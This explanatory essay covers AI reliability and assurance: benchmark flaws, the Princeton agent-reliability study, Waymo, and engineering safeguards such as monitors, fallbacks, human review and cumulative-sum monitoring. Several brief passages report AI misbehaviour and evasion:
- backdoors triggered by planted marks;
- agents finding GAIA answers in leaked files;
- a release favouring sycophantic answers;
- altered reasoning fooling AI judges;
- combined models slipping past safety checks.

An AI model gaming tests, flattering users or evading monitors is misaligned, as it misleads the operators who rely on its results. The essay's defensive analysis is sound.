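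The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is tiny compared with language models. Even the small open models in Moon's abstention tests had 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 20 times as many. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are far smaller than the classifier, and their makers cut the number of layers to two or three to make verification feasible. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify the memory of graphics processors as a practical limit. In their tests on wide networks, dividing a network's parameters between two processors reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%, but the gap in size between these networks and language models remains very large.

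*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) explains that guarantees at the scale of language models cover the software around the model, a distribution of prompts, or the actions that a monitor permits, but not the network's worst case. For instance, an airline could prove that its ordering software never sends the maintenance assistant's order without a signature. That proof would hold whatever the model writes, but it wouldn't show that the order is for the right part.

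Sifakis's conclusion is therefore sound for today's large language models but too broad for neural networks as a whole. Faster verifiers would weaken his argument from complexity but not his argument about interpretation, because someone would still have to define a correct answer in a form a computer can check.

### Scores that belong to a configuration

Since nobody can prove that a large model answers correctly, buyers rely on benchmark scores, which can depend heavily on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model sees.

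The model didn't improve between the two tests. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because that test runs every model in the same software. The higher score shows what Astra can do with support designed for it. A company that runs Astra inside its own software uses neither configuration, so it needs a test of its own.

The test set can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, each with test cases that check whether a system's solution is right. Human reviewers screened the problems before release. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

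Flawed test cases can lower a model's score by marking correct solutions as wrong, while remembered solutions can raise it above the model's actual ability. Readers can't tell from the score alone how large either effect was. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models had failed, where flawed test cases were more likely. Newer test sets also need checking, and in 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark.

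### Looking for failures on purpose

Random testing finds rare failures slowly, so engineers also look for them directly. In stress testing, they run the system under the hardest conditions it should handle, such as the heaviest traffic or the longest documents. In fault injection, they break something on purpose. A tester could make the maintenance assistant's search tool return an error, or an outdated manual, and see whether the assistant notices. Lv and colleagues used fault injection when they disabled one of their agent's essential tools. In scenario search, a program changes the details of a situation step by step to bring the system closer to failure. For a self-driving car, it might vary the speed of the car ahead and the moment when it brakes. The adversary that beat KataGo found its strategy through a similar search.

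These methods can show that a failure is possible and help developers repair it. But the number of failures they find depends on where the testers looked and for how long. If a search program finds 40 crashes in 1,000 simulated drives, that doesn't mean the crash rate on the road is 4%, because the program picked the simulated drives for being dangerous. If it finds none, it may have searched in the wrong place.

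Testers can sometimes correct for testing rare cases more often than they occur. Suppose one drive in 1,000 is on ice, and a tester runs 500 icy drives and 500 ordinary ones. The car fails on ten of the icy drives and none of the others. The raw failure rate is 1%, but icy drives are rare, so they add only 0.001 × 2% = 0.002% to the failure rate in normal use. Random testing would have needed about 500,000 drives to include 500 icy ones.

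Most of the uncertainty now comes from the ordinary drives. By the rule of three, 500 clean drives show only that the failure rate on ordinary roads is below 0.6%, a bound 300 times the contribution from ice. Nessler and colleagues accept this kind of deliberate oversampling as long as testers adjust the results and justify the adjustment mathematically. The adjustment requires knowing how common each kind of case is in use, which nobody knows for conditions that haven't been listed.

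Stress tests can't replace tests on ordinary cases, because an AI system that passes the hardest tests may still fail easier ones. Sifakis cites simulations in which automated driving systems handled a difficult situation and then failed in an easier version of it, with fewer vehicles or more room. Engineers often assume that conventional systems won't fail in this way.

Some failures are almost impossible to find by any kind of testing. An attacker who can alter the training data may plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a sign. The National Academies say that testers can't try every possible trigger. A model with a backdoor could pass 300,000 random trials and still fail every time the attacker shows it the mark. Its failure rate in use would then depend on how often the attacker shows the mark, which testers can't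 learn from a sample of ordinary cases.

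## The measured record of current systems

Any test can miss backdoors and rare conditions, but a tester can learn a lot about reliability by repeating a task, rewording it or breaking one of the agent's tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report running such tests at Princeton University on agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They conclude that accuracy rose quickly over those two years while reliability improved only a little.

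### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always completes the same 90 tasks and fails the other ten. Agent B has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If a tester picks a task at random and runs it five times, A has a 90% chance of passing all five runs, but B has only a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance.

If a task counts as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the ranking reverses, with A at 90% and B at 99.999%. Benchmarks use both measures, called pass^k (all k attempts succeed) and pass@k (at least one does). A is usually easier to deploy because the operator can find the ten tasks it fails and give them to a person, whereas B might fail any task on any day.

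Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here, T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t. Agent A scores 1, because each of its pₜ is either 1 or 0. Agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure has to be read together with accuracy.

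An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website. A task the agent completed four times out of five now scores 0.36.

The new formula still gives agents scores that are too high when there are few runs. A task that an agent completes half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the average score over many sets of five is 0.2. Agent B would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

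### What the Princeton team tested

GAIA, one of the two benchmarks, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it passes if the final state of the database is correct.

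The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench describes answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, and tasks that were impossible because their dates had passed. Such errors distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Scores for predictability and safety improved for almost all agents on the 26 sound tasks, but scores for consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

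The protocol was five runs of each task, at temperature zero for models that have this setting. The team then disturbed the tasks in three ways.

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- Software injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of the agent's calls to tools.
- Tools returned the same information in another format, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

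After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each task for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The team combined the results into four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs? | Average of the three parts |
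| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up under the three disturbances? | Disturbed accuracy divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 and averaged |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)² |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | 1 minus (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

In the predictability score, a result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task, while one that is 60% confident and fails loses 0.36. The robustness score compares totals, so changes that cancel out don't affect it. If rewording the tasks makes an agent fail ten it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its robustness score is still 1.

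Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The safety score can hide problems too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on τ-bench despite breaking a rule in 6.4% of cases, because the score weights violations by severity, which averaged 0.6 (1 − 0.064 × 0.6 ≈ 0.96).

### Results

Two OpenAI models released four months apart show the general pattern. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures come from its *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

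| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

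GPT-5.5 was almost twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA but hardly more consistent. Its consistency score of 0.60 means that two runs of the same question would have different outcomes roughly 25% to 30% of the time. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and costs varied widely. Most of GPT-5.5's gain in overall reliability on GAIA came from robustness.

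The 15 models scored between 0.66 and 1.00 on GAIA for handling reworded requests, and 14 of them scored at least 0.95 for handling faults. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with a rephrased request. However, the fault test seems to have been mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive retries. This leaves 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults, so the agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls.

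Recent models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely on average, but for many models it still does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, was the worst of all 15 at this. Its discrimination score of 0.57 was close to chance, so an operator could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

Newer agents also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the oldest model violated at least one rule in 64% of cases, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's average severity was 0.6, above the 0.5 the team assigns to a medium violation.

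Small differences on τ-bench mean little. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, which would be three runs of each of the 26 tasks. It does not fit five runs of each, because no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. The difference in consistency between the two OpenAI models would then be a single task.

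### Whether reliability really lags behind accuracy

Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability has the narrower range partly because every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, so that component of the score could not rise much.

Outcome consistency also tends to fall before it rises as accuracy improves. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and it becomes less so when it starts to succeed some of the time. Claude 3 Haiku had an outcome consistency of 0.80 with an accuracy of 17%. The eight agents with accuracies between 44% and 72% scored between 0.55 and 0.73, and the four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87. This pattern may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest instead that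 larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching, and that developers keep making harder benchmarks. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Higher accuracy raises this minimum, but at 80% or 90% two agents can still differ as much as A and B.

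Another objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. That is reasonable, but it means no single ranking by overall reliability will suit everyone.

The paper also acknowledges several limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, relies on a language model to judge safety, and does not test deliberate attacks. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The scores do not give a probability of working without failure over a stated period, because there is no agreed definition of failure for agents and no fixed range of tasks. Pan and colleagues,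 who cite the study, would add measures of how well a system recovers and how well people can govern it.

GAIA also had to be fixed, because a Princeton team found in an audit that agents could get the right answers from a file in their working directory or from copies of the benchmark online. The team blocked both sources before publishing its final results. An agent that looked up its answers could have seemed accurate and consistent without being able to do the tasks.

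### Other tests and later models

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) also tests agents with repeated runs, reworded requests and failing tools. It cites an earlier τ-bench result in which agents' success rate fell from 60% on single attempts to 25% when they had to succeed in several trials. *ReliabilityBench* is a separate benchmark, so it isn't a check on the Princeton figures.

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6, which was released after the models in the Princeton study, regressed on some workflows. Toloka reviewed 153 workflows whose results had changed strongly. In two thirds of those that got worse, GPT-5.6 had taken unnecessary actions, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or had written a wrong value. It often did the difficult part correctly and then kept acting. The other 11 upgrades Toloka tested all improved results. Toloka sells data and evaluation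 services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. It also could not rule out an unannounced change in how the provider ran the model.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Benchmark tasks last minutes, and a mistake in τ-bench harms nobody. Alphabet's Waymo has a much longer record in a more dangerous setting, carrying passengers through city traffic in driverless cars.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. By the end of January 2025, the cars had driven 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with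 serious injuries, but such crashes were so few that the true reduction could be much smaller.

The result depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. A national average would be misleading because it includes motorways and country roads. The Waymo team used police-reported crashes on comparable streets in the same areas, and raised the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. Suppose police record 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and the cars have 0.6. Even without the adjustment, the cars have 70% fewer. If police miss a third of the human drivers' injury crashes, the human rate is really 3 and the cars have 80% fewer.

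Critics can also point out that Waymo's employees wrote the paper, and that the figures for human drivers include drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Insurance claims avoid the problem of unreported crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

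The record up to January 2025 shows little about deaths. At the death rate RAND used in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence.

Crash rates also leave out some failures. In late 2025, the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases in which Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after an update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled the software. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city, and many of the cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that some sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests piled up. The staff could handle occasional requests, but the power cut caused many cars to send them at once.

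### What may explain Waymo's record

Several features of Waymo's service probably contribute to its record. The cars drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped and approved, so software enforces many of their operating limits. They combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Darkness affects a camera but not lidar, so the sensors are less likely to fail together than three cameras would be. Waymo monitors the whole fleet and can update every car after one makes a mistake. Remote staff can send a car guidance when it signals for help, but the car still does the driving, and it can usually slow down or stop when its software computes high uncertainty.

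The crash comparison can't show how much each feature contributes, because all the cars have all of them. The features don't ensure safety by themselves. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, also used lidar, a limited operating area and remote staff, but California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

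Waymo's record still counts against a broad reading of the six-premise argument. It shows that a system can meet unlisted conditions every day, without a driver to check its actions, and injure fewer people than human drivers do. However, the evidence came mostly from use, and from a task where failures are clear and can be counted per mile. An office agent with access to mail and payments often lacks both clear failures and an obvious unit for measuring their rate, and its operator may not learn of a wrong payment for weeks.

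### Breast screening with a radiologist reading every scan

A controlled trial in Sweden tested a medical AI system with much less autonomy. It included more than 105,000 women, and Veronica Hernström and colleagues published results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned the women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI, in which a model scored each scan for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

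Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings with AI. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. The rate of cancers that appear between screenings is a stronger test, because it includes those that screening missed. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload did not seem to cause more missed cancers.

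The trial measured radiologists and a model working together. It doesn't show what would happen if the model cleared low-risk scans without anyone looking at them, or if a hospital used the model with different scanners or a different patient population.

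## Deploying systems that will sometimes fail

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every scan, so the model alone could not clear a woman who had cancer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish this kind of safe use of AI from safe AI. In safe use, engineers accept that the model will make mistakes and build the rest of the system to contain them, whereas in safe AI, developers try to make the model itself trustworthy.

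### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Engineers know exactly how conventional software works but not how a neural network works, so Bloomfield and Rushby want them to treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. Developers train language models to suppress harmful and useless output, but there are so many possible defects, each so rare, that training is bound to miss some. An outside check can stop errors that nobody foresaw. For example, payment software that rejects every refund larger than the price of the order will do so whether the cause was an oddly worded request, an outdated policy or a lie.

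Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, add that developers who have to show that a model is safe must constrain it, and so lose some of the performance that made it attractive. If a separate component provides the safety, the model can even keep learning while in use, because that component doesn't depend on how the model works.

The more of the work an AI does, the more its safety matters. Conventional software can compare a refund with a price, but it can't tell whether an agent judged a photograph of a broken vase fairly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such work will probably take more AI, and they want the checker to differ from the system it checks and be demonstrably more reliable. A company with such a checker might consider using it for the job itself, although checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. People can also mislead AI checkers.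 *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites an experiment in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of AI judges by up to 90%.

A better model also reduces the work that outside checks create, because it triggers them less often. Winther and Fredriksen point out that unexpected behaviour by the AI tends to trigger the safety functions, causing an interruption instead of an accident. If a guard stops 5% of 2,000 requests a day, staff have 100 cases to sort out, compared with two if it stops 0.1%.

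Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem", but they assert this more than they argue for it in their two-page position paper. Their advice is more convincing for companies that deploy models, because these companies usually can't retrain the models they buy but can decide what to build around them.

### Limits on cases and permissions

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle its 2,000 refund requests a day. The shop first defines failure as paying a refund that its policy rules out, refusing or underpaying one that is due, promising something the policy doesn't offer, or revealing another customer's details. Referring a doubtful case to staff is not a failure.

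The shop then sets an operating envelope, which limits the agent's exposure to openness. The agent handles requests in English about orders of up to $100 placed in the past 90 days, and staff handle the rest. Waymo similarly restricts its cars to areas it has mapped and approved.

An envelope works best when ordinary software can check its limits. The shop's database holds the date and price of every order, so software can enforce those two limits whatever the model does. But no database records whether a customer is lying, so nothing would enforce a limit such as "honest requests only", and a new kind of fraud would get through. Some activities are also harder to describe in advance. The military paper on agent testing contrasts driving, where engineers can specify the weather, types of road and speeds, with military command, where an enemy is trying to upset the plan.

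Limited permissions reduce the agent's autonomy. Pan and colleagues advise operators to specify an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior employee's, but to restrict its permissions as they would an untrusted account's. A separate program that the agent can't alter should check every action before it takes effect. In the shop, this program pays refunds only to the original card, only once per order, and never for more than the customer paid.

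Actions that each pass these checks can still do harm together. If fraudsters file 200 claims of $90 in a day, the program could pay out $18,000 without breaking a rule. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend a second monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. The shop could also cap the daily total. If genuine refunds usually come to $40,000 a day, a cap of $60,000 limits the loss on the worst day. But if a manufacturer recalls a popular product, genuine claims may reach the cap by noon, and later customers will have to wait.

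The shop can make payments reversible by holding each one for 24 hours, but this helps only if someone checks them during that time. The hold also doesn't undo what the agent writes, so if the agent has promised a customer a refund, cancelling the payment doesn't take back the promise.

### A simpler system that takes over

A fallback limits the harm from fragility, because the operator doesn't need to know which small change made the model fail. Winther and Fredriksen describe how to add AI to a machine that already has a good conventional controller. A monitor watches the machine and decides, many times over, whether the AI or the old controller will give the next command. If the machine has no separate safety system, the engineers have to show three things:

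- The monitor will detect trouble and switch before the machine becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can then keep the machine safe.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

For example, suppose a chemical tank must stay below 100°C. The AI can heat it by at most 2°C a minute, and after the old controller takes over, the temperature can rise by another 6°C before it falls. If the monitor reads the temperature once a minute, it must switch to the old controller at 92°C. If a reading is just below 92°C, the AI continues, and the next reading could be just below 94°C. The old controller would then take over, and the tank could peak just below 100°C.

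The AI can therefore never hold the tank at 97°C, even if it could do so safely and make more of the product. Winther and Fredriksen note that monitoring the machine's state still gives the AI more freedom than vetting each command, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment.

An AI system with a monitor and a fallback can still fail if its parts share a weakness. If the AI and the monitor read the same thermometer, one fault can cause errors in both. The fallback may also need conditions that don't exist everywhere. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a few lines of code could keep a car in its lane by following a cable under the road, but this would work only on roads with a cable.

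The shop's fallback is a set of fixed rules. It refunds any item returned unopened to the warehouse within 30 days and sends all other requests to staff. If the rules settle 1,200 of the 2,000 daily requests and staff can handle 300, the backlog grows by 500 a day. The shop could run like this for a weekend but not for a month, so it needs to plan how to restore a working agent.

### Handing doubtful cases to people

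Referring doubtful cases to people deals with uncertainty. The shop can use a version of the abstention rule to decide which refunds to refer. If a $60 refund has a probability q of being wrong, paying it without review loses 60q dollars on average. A review costs $4 in staff time, so it is worthwhile when 60q > 4, or q is above 6.7%. For a $20 refund, the cutoff is 20%.

This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, reviewing the $60 refund saves 30q dollars, and the cutoff rises to 13%.

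Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

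A good model can help experts despite automation bias, since the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. But a company can't assume that its experts will catch a model's errors as often as they would get the same cases right on their own.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reviews research on people who supervise machines. It reports that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but people then recover less well when the automation fails. How much time they have to step in is one of the best predictors of whether they succeed, and it often matters more than experience. Explanations of the machine's output can help, but they sometimes make people rely on the machine even more.

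High approval rates are therefore hard to interpret. The paper notes that they rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. It recommends recording when and why people reject the system's recommendations. The shop could also add known errors to the cases it refers to staff. If it inserts 50 wrong refunds in a month and staff reject 30 of them, they are catching about 60%.

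*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* recommends that operators interact with a system continuously, not only in emergencies, so that they don't become desensitised to its alerts. It also acknowledges that human review is unsuitable where decisions must be made in real time.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits the harm from conditions that the tests missed. A shop deploying an AI agent can start by having the agent draft decisions while staff make the real ones. It can then let the agent decide 1% of requests, then 10%, and stop if something goes wrong. Engineers call this small first release a canary.

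A canary release, in which the agent handles only a small share of requests, provides little evidence about rare failures. At 1% of requests, the agent decides 20 cases a day, or 280 in two weeks. If it makes no errors in that time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood give two more reasons why canaries work less well for AI than for ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends heavily on what its users do, which changes over time, so a convincing trial may take too long. Companies also often run several models at once, and these can influence each other. In the shop, customers turned down by the new agent might try again and reach the old one, which would then receive more difficult cases.

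A poorly chosen measure can also mislead. Murphy and Underwood describe an OpenAI release that favoured overly supportive but disingenuous answers, partly because user feedback had supported the model's short-term behaviour. A refund agent that approved every request would also get excellent ratings from customers.

Going back to an earlier version isn't always easy either. Murphy and Underwood say that building a new model can take months and cost millions of dollars, and that even changing a model's instructions and testing the result may take days or weeks. So the shop should keep an earlier version that works, if its provider still offers one.

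### The cumulative sum test

Monitoring is the main defence against knowledge evolution, because it can show that a system has become less reliable since its last test. But Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 report in which half of the machine learning practitioners surveyed did not monitor their models' performance in use.

The cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is one way to detect a change. Suppose staff check 200 of the agent's decisions at random each day and normally find about two errors. The shop wants an early warning if the average doubles to four.

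1. The shop chooses a reference value between the normal number and the number it wants to detect. Here it chooses 3.
2. It starts a running total at 0.
3. Each day, it adds the number of errors found and subtracts 3. If the total falls below 0, it resets it to 0.
4. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, here 5.

If xₜ is the number of errors on day t, the running total is Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 3). The table shows eight days.

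| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The alarm comes on day 8. No single day had more than five errors, so someone checking each day separately might have attributed them all to chance, but the test adds up small excesses over several days. Resetting the total to zero stops a long run of good days from hiding a later rise.

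The alarm level sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. The figures below assume that errors are independent and that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after errors double |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 days | 3 days |
| 5 | About 190 days | 5 days |
| 8 | About 1,900 days | 8 days |

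A simpler rule would raise an alarm on any day with seven or more errors. It would give a false alarm about once every 220 days, roughly as often as the cumulative sum test at level 5, but would take nine days on average to detect the doubling.

If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the agent makes 20 extra errors in its 2,000 daily decisions. At level 5, the shop would have about 100 extra errors before the alarm. At level 8, it would have about 160, but it would almost never switch to the fallback on a false alarm. The best level depends on how much a wrong refund costs compared with a day on the fallback.

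False alarms become more frequent when an operator monitors many things at once. Ten independent tests at level 5 would together produce a false alarm about every 19 days. Errors may also come in clusters. Pan and colleagues studied how often driverless test cars in California left autonomous mode, and found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson model predicts. With that much variation, the alarm level would have to be higher to avoid extra false alarms.

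### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The refund example assumes that staff can tell within a day whether a decision was right. But if staff discover fraud only when a cardholder disputes a payment 30 days later, the alarm will also come 30 days later, after about 700 extra errors instead of 100. Staff never find out whether some decisions were right, because a customer whose valid claim the agent refused may shop elsewhere instead of complaining.

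The shop can investigate a random sample of decisions more thoroughly, but if staff can investigate only 20 cases a day, they need ten days to check 200, and the same test would take about 50 days to detect the doubling.

The shop could get substitute measures sooner, such as complaints, the share of requests the agent approves, or how often staff overrule it. But a substitute can improve while the real problem remains. In the California records from December 2017 to November 2019, Cruise's cars left autonomous mode about 7% less often per mile each month. Pan and colleagues treat this as measurable improvement, but warn that the measure does not count hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over.

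Operators can also look for unfamiliar inputs, which they can do without knowing how the system's decisions turned out. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* notes that many detectors of such inputs react more to harmless changes in the inputs than to changes in which answers are correct. It proposes giving a person an explanation of how the agent is handling each unfamiliar input. The paper doesn't test this proposal, and it acknowledges that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

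### What to record and when to test again

When an alarm sounds, the shop needs records of what happened. Pan and colleagues want a log to link each task to the system's configuration, the information and tools it used, the permissions checked, any human intervention, the effects and any recovery. For a refund, the log would include the versions of the model and the policy, the order details the agent looked up, the amount paid and any later correction. It would also cover successful requests, not only failures.

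The shop retests the agent when the provider updates the model, when the shop changes its instructions, tools or refund policy, when it adds a new type of product, or when the cumulative sum test raises an alarm.

An agent with memory can change even if none of these events happens. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically running it on a sample of live cases. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 10 of 500 requests, but the working agent and the frozen copy disagree on 40, the agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour, and the shop should test it again.

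### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby want companies to write one for the whole system, extending the "model cards" that developers publish about individual models. A short version for the refund agent might look like this.

| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claims | At most 2% of decisions within the envelope are wrong, and no refund exceeds $100. |
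| Evidence | Staff checked 3,000 random decisions and found 30 errors. Engineers tested the payment program's limit. |
| Argument | The sample came from real requests to the current version, so an error rate of 1% in the sample makes a true rate above 2% very unlikely. The payment program applies the $100 limit whatever the agent does. |
| Doubts | Staff may miss errors because they see the agent's decision first. Holiday shoppers may make different requests. |
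| Expiry | 1 December, or earlier if anything on the retest list happens. |

Engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn the argument. For example, if automation bias makes staff miss half the errors, the true error rate is about 2%, and the first claim may be false. The shop can check this by asking other staff to decide some of the same cases without seeing the agent's answers. It can't test the agent on this year's holiday requests before they arrive, so it sets the expiry date at the start of the season.

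The military paper finds that the weak point for agents is the argument that connects test evidence to a claim of safety. It cites an experiment in which attackers combined two models that each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests when attacked separately. Together, the models produced unsafe output 43% of the time. Test results for each model would have been accurate, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that the combined system was safe.

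When nobody can get the evidence to settle a doubt, the paper proposes "defined expiry conditions and assigned ownership", so that the approval doesn't last indefinitely and a known person or body is responsible for the uncertainty. It describes fielding a system as a continuing decision, usually made by an authority outside the test organisation. The proposal is general and untested, so an operator would have to work out the details.

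In the shop, nobody knows how many customers give up after the agent wrongly refuses them. The shop could make its head of customer service responsible for this uncertainty. She would accept it until 1 December, have staff phone 50 refused customers a month, and pause the agent if more than five of them had a valid claim. She needs the authority to pause it, because otherwise she would be responsible for a risk she couldn't control.

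### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The article doesn't define the appropriate level, but the Act requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy.

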